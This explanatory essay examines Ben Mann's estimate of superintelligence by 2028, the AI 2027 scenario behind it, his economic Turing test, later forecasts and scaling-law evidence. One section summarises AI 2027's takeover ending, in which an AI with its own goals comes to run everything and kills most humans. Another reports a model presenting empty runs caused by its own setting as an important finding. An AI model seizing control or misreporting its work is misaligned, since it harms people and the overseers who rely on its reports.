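# Ben Mann's timelines for superintelligence and transformative AI

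## Mann's 2028 estimate and the AI 2027 forecast behind it

In two podcast interviews in mid-2025, Ben Mann, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, discussed whether superintelligence might arrive by about 2028. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, though Mann uses the word more loosely. The 2028 date came mostly from AI 2027, a scenario written by other people, but summaries of the interviews tend to present it as Mann's own prediction.

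Before Anthropic, Mann worked at OpenAI on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. He left with the group that founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and has worked there since it began in January 2021. He now leads its experimental arm, Anthropic Labs, with the Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger. It is unclear whether Mann counts as a founder of Anthropic. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that a footnote in the company's share prospectus of 26 October 2026 describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" and leaves him out of the group of seven whose special share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes. A spokesperson said it was still fair to use the title. The weight given to his forecast should depend instead on his years of building these systems, his employer's interest in people expecting fast progress,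 and the fact that he is not a forecaster by trade.

Mann's "50th percentile" is a median date, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 22 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2028. Those add up to 50 percent, so the median falls at the end of 2028. The remaining 50 percent might be split into 25 percent for 2029 to 2032, 15 percent for 2033 to 2045, and 10 percent for later or never. This forecaster has a 2028 median but still sees a one in four chance of reaching 2033 without superintelligence. If 2028 passed without it, that would be only mild evidence against the forecast. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, which is earlier than the median, and this difference matters for AI 2027.

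### What Mann said

The first interview, No Priors' *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?*, came out on 12 June 2025. Sarah Guo and Elad Gil discussed the title question with Mann, among other topics. The only link in the show notes goes to the AI 2027 website.

On 20 July Mann appeared on Lenny's Podcast, Lenny Rachitsky's interview show. The episode opens with short clips, and in one Mann seems to say that the 50th percentile for some kind of superintelligence "is now like 2028". A listener who heard only that clip would take 2028 as his own median. PM Genome's profile *Benjamin Mann* lists the line among his notable quotes.

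Mann's full answer, about 46 minutes in, differs from the clip at the start. According to the transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), when Rachitsky asked for his prediction, Mann said he mostly defers to "the superforecasters" and picked out one forecast as probably the best available. He joked that its makers had moved to 2028 but did not want to change the name because they had already bought the domain. He then gave his own judgement that even odds within "just a small handful of years" is "probably reasonable". Mann therefore attributed 2028 to the forecasters and gave no specific year for his own 50th percentile estimate. The clip looks like an edit that joins the two statements.

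The show's own page for the episode, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, states the estimate even more strongly. It advertises an explanation of why AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) is "likely coming by 2027-2028". This wording replaces even odds with "likely" and starts the range a year earlier.

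Mann almost certainly meant AI 2027, although the transcript names Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many users. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and a language model formatted it, so the name could easily be an error. Podcasts Distilled (2025), in a summary under the same title as the episode, names AI 2027, as does Transcripts Wiki's *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* (2025), which draws on a different transcript file. The strongest evidence is the joke about regretting the year in the forecast's name, because Metaculus has no year in its name. The difference matters because deferring to Metaculus would mean deferring to the median of a crowd, whereas AI 2027 was written by a few people who share an office and hold many of the same assumptions.

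Mann took the year from AI 2027 and endorsed it fairly warmly. He thought the forecast was probably more accurate than people gave it credit for, citing the steady improvement of models, the easy gains still left in training them and the worldwide build-up of data centres. He also said that ten years earlier any such date would have been "completely made up". If by a small handful of years he meant three to five, his range was mid-2028 to mid-2030. It is fair to say that in July 2025 he found AI 2027's date credible and would not have been shocked by one a year or two later.

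### The scenario he relied on

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story of how AI might progress from the systems of that spring to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland recalls in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he wrote a first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them readable, which probably contributed a lot to AI 2027's roughly one million visits in its first few weeks.

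AI 2027 describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Through 2025 and 2026, AI gets better at writing code and begins to speed up this research. AI 2027 estimates that in early 2026 software progress is 1.5 times as fast, so a year brings as much progress as eighteen months would with human researchers alone. In early 2027, AI comes close to automating coding completely. China steals the leading American company's model, which tightens the race between the two countries. From there, each generation of AI is better at designing the next, so research keeps accelerating. Within about a year, the company goes from automated coding to automated research, and then to AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

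Warning signs then suggest that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. AI 2027 has an ending for each outcome. If they race on, which the authors thought more likely, the AI gradually comes to run nearly everything and kills almost all humans in 2030. If they slow down, a pause of a few months is just long enough to solve the safety problem. Lifland concedes that humanity gets lucky in this ending. He and his co-authors tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem so quickly, but could not find one they believed.

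Kokotajlo described the same sequence in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects the companies to automate their own research before law or other professions, so most people would still be doing their ordinary jobs when superintelligence appears inside a data centre. Mann prefers to recognise the event by the share of paid jobs that AI could hold, so he and the forecasters he cites may be watching for different things.

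Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to come true, and Lifland says the team accepted that in exchange for something concrete to argue about. They also didn't just write down the most likely outcome for each month, which would have made the scenario much too calm. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any one month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52 percent.

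The date in AI 2027's title came more from judgement than calculation. When the writing began, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. Lifland remembers him reasoning that AI already did well at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train it for those. Lifland is not sure which event the median referred to. He thinks it was AGI, and that Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence may have been 2030. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later, but nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 the most likely single year, or nearly so. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting, so the team kept 2027.

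Mann's joke about the domain name is therefore nearly accurate, since the authors' date was later than the one in their title. But the slip Lifland describes came before publication, so it wasn't a response to the forecast beginning to fail. If Lifland remembers correctly, the date Mann gave for superintelligence was at least partly a date for something less advanced.

### Are the authors superforecasters?

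Mann's plural, "superforecasters", is a little generous to the team. The term has a fairly specific meaning, which comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where a small share of participants beat the rest year after year on questions with clear answers. Lifland fits that meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls him a superforecaster and notes that he ranks first on the forecasting platform of RAND, an American research institute. Kokotajlo is known instead for a 2021 essay about what the years to 2026 would look like, much of which held up. He and Lifland describe him as a former OpenAI researcher with a good record of AI predictions, and do not use Tetlock's term for him.

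Even Lifland's record in forecasting tournaments is only partial evidence that he can forecast superintelligence. Tournament questions mostly close within months, and forecasters learn from hundreds of them, but nobody has ever scored a forecast of superintelligence. Later in the Lenny's interview, Mann made a similar point when he warned that there are very few comparable past cases from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, though he did not apply it to his 2028 estimate.

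In June 2025, a physicist who writes as "titotal" published the most detailed critique of AI 2027's numerical model. The model extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete, and in one version each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T and the third 0.81T, and the infinite series adds up to 10T. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length after 10T months, however short the tasks AI can complete today, and titotal argued that there was little evidence for preferring it to an ordinary exponential. Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the curve's shape, arguing that the skills needed for one-month and two-month tasks differ less than those needed for one-day and two-day tasks.

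That defence is reasonable, but it rests on plausibility, and a small change in the assumed 10 percent moves the date a lot. At 5 percent, the same series adds up to 20T.

Lifland later said on AXRP that the team wrote the timelines model late in the project, mainly to explain reasoning they had already done, and that it did not generate the date in the story. Faults in the model therefore weaken the forecast less than titotal's readers might suppose. But they also leave it with less support than its appendices suggest, because it then rests on the considered opinion of a few well-informed people. Mann was passing on this opinion when he told Rachitsky that the date was not "pulled out of somebody's hat".

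In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang argues that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is counterproductive if one wants good outcomes, and that a vivid story backed by credentials misleads people who have thought little about AI. Lifland's explanation for the two endings, that the team feared a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, partly answers this. But her objection is about how forecasts affect their readers, so it could be right even if superintelligence arrived when predicted.

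### How the forecast has moved since

The AI 2027 team has revised its dates several times since Mann spoke, first making them later and then moving them part of the way back. The team released a new model around the end of 2025, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in press coverage of the change.

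Much of the difficulty is that the milestone changed along with the date. The project's updates now lead with the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is an early step in the AI 2027 forecast, well short of superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 when the new model came out. About three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. AI Productivity's news item on the update, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), reports that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

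In the next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (16 August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier again. They were somewhat more confident in the new dates because they had improved both the model and the evidence behind it. The earlier version relied on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. The update adds methods that use AI companies' revenue and AI's measured boost to programmers' work.

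Comparing these dates with Mann's 2028 requires adding the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which was about a year in AI 2027. On the same assumption, Kokotajlo's spring figure implies superintelligence around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2031. These dates are rough because medians for successive steps do not strictly add up, and the August revision would make both slightly earlier. Still, Kokotajlo's version of the forecast Mann borrowed has probably moved about a year later, and Lifland's is later still. Kokotajlo's implied date remains within Mann's small handful of years, while Lifland's is about a year beyond it.

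### Other forecasts

Anthropic's official position was bolder than that of Mann, who chose a later date and based it on someone else's forecast. The company has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 post, put the chance of that at around 6 percent, but called transformatively powerful AI more likely than not within ten years.

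Forecasts from 2026 are hard to compare because nearly every forecaster dates a different event. Jack Clark, one of the seven founders named in the Anthropic prospectus, puts the chance of an AI fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a median of 2031 for automated AI research. Both events are similar steps towards superintelligence, yet the two forecasts differ by several years. If superintelligence follows within a year or so of such a step, Clark's forecast is consistent with Mann's estimate, but Greenblatt's is not.

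The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. Matching the best experts is a slightly lower bar than far exceeding them, so this forecast is also slightly later than a 2028 median for superintelligence.

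The researcher Ege Erdil gave the most directly comparable estimate in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion, the runaway version of the feedback loop in AI 2027, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Mann gives 50 percent to a similar event by the same deadline. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two seem to disagree less about current models than about the feedback loop. Someone who doubts that automated research would speed itself up so quickly has no reason to expect superintelligence soon after automated coding.

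Mann himself does not seem to have given a newer date in public. As Dina notes, he did sign "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies used the letter to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. His signature suggests that he takes the prospect of AI research running itself seriously enough to want a way to slow it. We can't infer a date from it, since someone who expects that in 2035 could sign as well as someone who expects it in 2028.

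## What event Mann is dating: transformative AI and the economic Turing test

Mann dislikes the term AGI, the usual name for what he expects to have happened by 2028. In the transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he calls it a loaded term that he seldom uses inside Anthropic any more. He prefers "transformative AI", which depends on whether AI is transforming society and the economy rather than on whether it can do everything people can. Others share his complaint. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the argument that today's best systems exceed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so two people using the word may mean quite different things.

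Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, summarises his definition as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, but much faster. Nobody could confirm such a transition until it was well under way, so it is hard to put a date on. Mann keeps Karnofsky's focus on effects but adds a test that an employer could run much earlier.

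### How the test works

In the original Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mann's judge is an employer. On Lenny's Podcast he described roughly this procedure:

1. An employer takes on an agent for a particular job, on a contract of one to three months, without knowing whether it is a person or a machine.
2. At the end of the contract, the employer decides whether to hire the agent.
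3. If the employer decides to hire, and the agent turns out to be a machine, the AI has passed for that job.
4. Testers repeat this for a basket of jobs, giving each job a weight according to the money it accounts for, much as an inflation index weights a basket of goods.
5. If the AI passes for about 50 percent of the basket, it counts as transformative.

A month earlier, on No Priors, Mann described the test with a one-month contract and a basket of 50 percent of economically valuable tasks. The later version uses jobs instead of tasks. Mann said on Lenny's Podcast that the exact thresholds don't matter much, but the change from tasks to jobs matters more than he suggests, as one of the hard cases below shows.

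Lenny's Newsletter calls it "Ben's 'economic Turing test'", although Mann told Rachitsky that he didn't come up with it. It is unclear who coined the phrase, but the idea is at least twenty years old. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes a 2005 paper by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test" and measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Mann's version adds the blind trial and the weighting by money. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had proposed a different test based on money, which measures what an AI can earn and doesn't involve an employer.

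### Why weighting by money changes the result

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five jobs, and an AI passes the trial for three of them.

| Job | Workers | Pay per worker | Wage bill | Does the AI pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Accountant | 10 | $100,000 | $1.0 million | Yes |
| Customer service agent | 20 | $40,000 | $0.8 million | Yes |
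| Nurse | 20 | $80,000 | $1.6 million | No |
| Warehouse worker | 40 | $35,000 | $1.4 million | No |
| Total | 100 | | $6.3 million | |

The AI passes the test for jobs that employ 40 of the 100 workers, which is less than half. But those jobs pay $3.3 million of the $6.3 million in wages, or 52 percent, so the AI is transformative by Mann's measure. An AI that could replace only the customer service agents and warehouse workers would not be, because they make up 60 percent of the workers but earn 35 percent of the wages.

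The AI itself can also change the weights. If competition from AI halved developers' pay, the three jobs would account for $2.55 million of $5.55 million, or 46 percent, and the AI would drop back below the threshold without having become any worse. Testers could avoid this by fixing the weights in a base year, but then the choice of year matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800. A test using weights from that year would therefore date transformative AI to long before computers existed.

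### Hard cases

An employer would almost certainly notice within a month that a worker was a robot, so the blind trial really only works for jobs done through a screen. Mann doesn't say how to treat physical jobs. If they count as failures, AI has to pass for well over half of desk work to reach 50 percent overall. He did say that Chinese humanoid robots costing about $20,000 mainly lack intelligence, and that whether AI could supply it would become a practical question within a couple of years.

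That now looks like a reasonable guess. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from the company's own index of robot-control models. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in the three months to November 2026. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

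Licensed jobs raise a legal problem. A hospital checks a doctor's licence before the doctor starts work, so an AI could not begin the trial unless somebody lied. Testers could ignore the licence and measure only ability, but the basket would then include jobs that no machine may lawfully hold, and passing the test for those jobs would do little to transform the economy.

The hardest case is an AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in every job but cannot do any whole job. It scores about 80 percent under the wording Mann used on No Priors and zero under the wording he used a month later. Some economists expect something close to this. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones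 argues that automation always leaves some bottlenecks that only people can clear. The No Priors wording handles this case better, because a score of zero would be misleading. An employee with only a fifth of the old tasks left could in principle do five times as much work, if checking the AI's share took no time.

Weighting by money also gives almost no weight to AI research, the job that matters most in AI 2027, because AI researchers earn a tiny share of the world's wages. An AI that could replace all of them and nobody else would cover almost none of Mann's basket, yet it would start the feedback loop that AI 2027 describes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to benchmarks that choose their subjects by share of GDP. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and AI self-improvement,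 because they expect the effects of frontier models to be very uneven.

### Growth above 10 percent

Mann's second sign is growth in world output of more than 10 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent when he spoke. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent growth and in about 7 years at 10 percent. Over 23 years, 10 percent growth would multiply output by about nine.

He then wondered what life would be like if output doubled every year, which is growth of 100 percent, ten times the rate he had just proposed as a sign. Some economists use a threshold between the two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a proposal of at least 30 percent a year, at which output doubles in a little over two and a half years.

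Mann expects AI's effects to lag behind its abilities because institutions change slowly, so his two signs would give different dates. If AI could pass for half of money-weighted jobs in 2028 and businesses took five years to reorganise around it, growth might not pass 10 percent until 2033. Someone watching only the growth figures would conclude that Mann had been wrong by five years. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also stresses this gap. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

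### Mann's superintelligence and AI 2027's

When Rachitsky asked how he would define the moment superintelligence arrives, Mann said it "comes back to the economic Turing test" and to AI passing that test for "some sufficient number of jobs". Half an hour earlier, he had used the same test to define transformative AI. Lenny's Newsletter links the test to a third term, AGI.

Mann's economic Turing test is a much lower bar than that of AI 2027, the forecast he took his date from. AI 2027 forecasts AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. To pass Mann's test, an AI only has to be worth hiring, as most employees are.

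This probably makes his estimate more plausible. Any AI that met AI 2027's standard could also pass the economic Turing test for nearly all desk jobs, so AI should pass the test for that kind of work no later than it reaches superintelligence, and might pass years earlier. Even if superintelligence takes until 2029 or 2031, as the AI 2027 team's newer dates imply, AI could still pass for half of desk jobs by 2028. Physical jobs could delay a pass on the full basket, because warehouses and hospitals would need capable robots as well as better software.

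### Tests of AI on real work

Nobody seems to have run the economic Turing test as Mann describes it. The research group Epoch AI has done something fairly close by trying to automate its own staff. In a first round in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results against what it expects of employees, with 100 percent meaning it could safely hand over the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

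Hong and colleagues count 65 percent of the work as failures, because a manager would have rejected each piece or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about the models it was studying. An employer might forgive a new researcher for the first mistake, but the second would make the rest of the report hard to trust.

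Hong (2026) assessed the next models in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, no higher than the October leaders, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. That standard is arguably the fairer comparison, since Mann's trial begins with a contract.

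Nothing passed, also partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unfit to hire.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said that if he were running it today he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff with doctorates or on their way to one. He defends the remark in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), after a mostly negative reaction, including from former colleagues. His choice covers whole jobs, as Mann's test does, but it is hypothetical and he knows which candidate is the AI. Relying on the AI's work for a month might change his mind.

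The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The average project took about 25 hours and was worth about $580. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

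The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* has 16.1 percent for Fable 5, evidently an earlier figure.) Stronger models have come out since July, so the current rate is probably higher. The July rate would have to roughly triple to reach half of the projects.

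One of those projects also shows why a trial should last longer than a quick look at the finished product. A client wanted a bathroom redesign with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also tested an automated judge, which was less able than the human judges to open and inspect such files. It put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, nearly three times the human judges' figure.

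OpenAI's GDPval, another test built from professional work, is less useful for judging Mann's claim. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect scores on all three to rise as AI becomes more useful. But the tasks are well defined and self-contained, whereas employees spend much of a three-month contract finding out what the task is, so even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job.

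### Growth and adoption so far

The growth sign is much further off. World growth is still close to the 3 percent Mann mentioned. In the United States, where AI companies are strongest, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1 percent in a year, which is unremarkable. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, so any lag between AI's abilities and their economic effect is far from over.

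In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's own research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model how faster AI adoption might affect the economy by 2030. They present three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, and GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial one, GDP is 8.3 percent higher, or roughly two extra points of growth a year if the gain is even over four years. Only the extreme scenario passes Mann's threshold, with growth of 15 percent a year, GDP 32 percent higher and nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed.

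In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which is close to Mann's 50 percent. His two signs would arrive at nearly the same time, because the scenario counts work that AI is doing, while an employer's trial shows only what it could do. The model leaves out advances in robotics and much of the feedback from AI research into better AI, so it could not produce the intelligence explosion in AI 2027.

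Korinek and colleagues say AI's muted effects on the labour market so far fit either a modest future or the very beginning of an extreme one. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so economic data from 2026 is little help in telling them apart.

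## Why Mann expects AI progress to continue

Mann has not set out a full argument for expecting superintelligence within a few years, but his remarks on Lenny's Podcast contain four premises: that scaling laws still hold, that the inputs to AI development keep growing, that the methods keep improving, and that models can improve themselves if they can run experiments. These premises depend on one another more than he suggested, so if one is wrong, the others are probably weaker.

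### Scaling laws still hold

A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's error falls predictably as its developers add computing power (usually shortened to "compute"), data or model size. The best-known one comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them then at OpenAI. They studied pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large amount of text. Their measure of error was the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. If developers divide their compute well between a larger model and more data, the loss follows a power law:

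loss = k × compute^(−0.05)

Here k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 percent. Starting from a loss of 3.0, ten times the compute brings it to 2.67 and a hundred times brings it to 2.38. Each further 11 percent cut takes another tenfold increase in compute, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

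Mann was struck by how far this pattern extends. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he remarks that many laws of physics don't hold across 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The 2020 paper reported some trends spanning more than seven, and the GPT-3 paper, which Mann helped to write, followed the compute trend for about two more. Together they cover about nine orders of magnitude, a range a million times smaller than the one he mentioned. He may have had unpublished results in mind or been speaking loosely. A pure power law can't continue forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) allows for this by adding a constant to the formula, a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below.

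AI companies rarely publish their pre-training losses, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in late 2026. OpenAI's figures came from its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the same data as confirmation that pre-training still brings gains.

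OpenAI's chart does confirm that, but it is only indirect evidence for the scaling law. The chart plots loss against date, while the law describes what happens when the same methods get more compute. A steeper fall in loss could come from more compute or from better methods, and what Anthropic has disclosed about its own compute suggests better methods.

By the time Mann spoke, the companies also relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. He said the industry needed this shift to keep the scaling laws going, and Anthropic's figures support this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pre-training loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release of the figures. By this measure, the Sonnet models gained nothing from pre-training between June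 2024 and February 2025, yet their score on Anthropic's composite capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time finding out whether reinforcement learning scales as predictably as pre-training. They measured how often a model solved maths problems it had not trained on. An S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

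pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute, R is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 25 percent, has a ceiling of 61 percent, and reaches the halfway point after 2,000 hours of compute, with B equal to 1. It solves 43 percent of the problems after 2,000 hours, 58 percent after 20,000, and 61 percent after 200,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, and the second adds only 3.

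This ceiling is the best objection to Mann's first premise. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same percentage cut, but here the gains shrink almost to nothing. However, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent just by using more precise numbers in the model's final layer, and each curve applies to only one model and one set of training problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that Khatri and colleagues' larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

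*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the levelling-off usually appears only far beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Until then, a formula in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points fits about as well. The paper's predictions in maths were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, a very short range compared with nine orders of magnitude. Its predictions for coding and planning varied more.

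The compute used for reinforcement learning could also grow quickly at first because it started small. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A developer could increase that amount about 27-fold before it matched pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Once reinforcement learning takes up much of a developer's compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as that budget.

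Mann compared the shift to the semiconductor industry, which now focuses less on transistor density and more on how much computation fits in a data centre. He said the definition has to change a little, but the change is larger than he makes it sound. Packing in more transistors used to make each one cheaper, while doubling the size of a data centre roughly doubles its cost. Similarly, the newer AI curves differ from the 2020 scaling law. They relate compute to the pass rate on chosen tasks instead of to loss, and they have a different shape and a much shorter record.

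A broader claim still holds, which is that developers keep finding ways to turn compute into capability. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes a recent example, in which some models keep improving as they spend more compute on answering, even when they use more than they did on any training task. This is probably the claim that matters for superintelligence, but it is a track record rather than a law, and no curve shows how long it will last.

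### Inputs keep growing

When Rachitsky asked what most limits model improvement, Mann named chips, data centres and power. He said that ten times as many chips might not make progress ten times faster, but would speed it up significantly. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt that gives a similar result. In this model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times the compute with the same researchers makes progress about 2.8 times as fast.

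Mann put the industry's capital spending at about $300 billion a year and said it was roughly doubling annually. That has held up fairly well. Tom's Hardware puts the 2025 spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion, and the plans Fortune listed in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. That would be an increase of up to 80 percent from four companies alone, though not all of the money goes to AI.

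Compute has grown faster than spending, presumably because newer chips do more per dollar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in capacity at 2.6 times as of November 2026. The leading developers can increase their compute even faster by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half.

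Spending can't double every year for long. If it doubled annually from $300 billion in 2025, it would reach $2.4 trillion in 2028, which is enormous but conceivable at roughly 2 percent of world output. By 2031 it would reach $19 trillion, more than a tenth of world output.

Investors may stop funding this spending well before then. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. The building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent. Reuters attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

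Existing commitments should keep much of the construction going for a while, so this objection is probably stronger against a date in the 2030s than against 2028. Someone who expects compute to grow much more slowly after about 2030 should put more of the probability before that year and less in the years just after it.

AI data centres need chips as well as power. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia does. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

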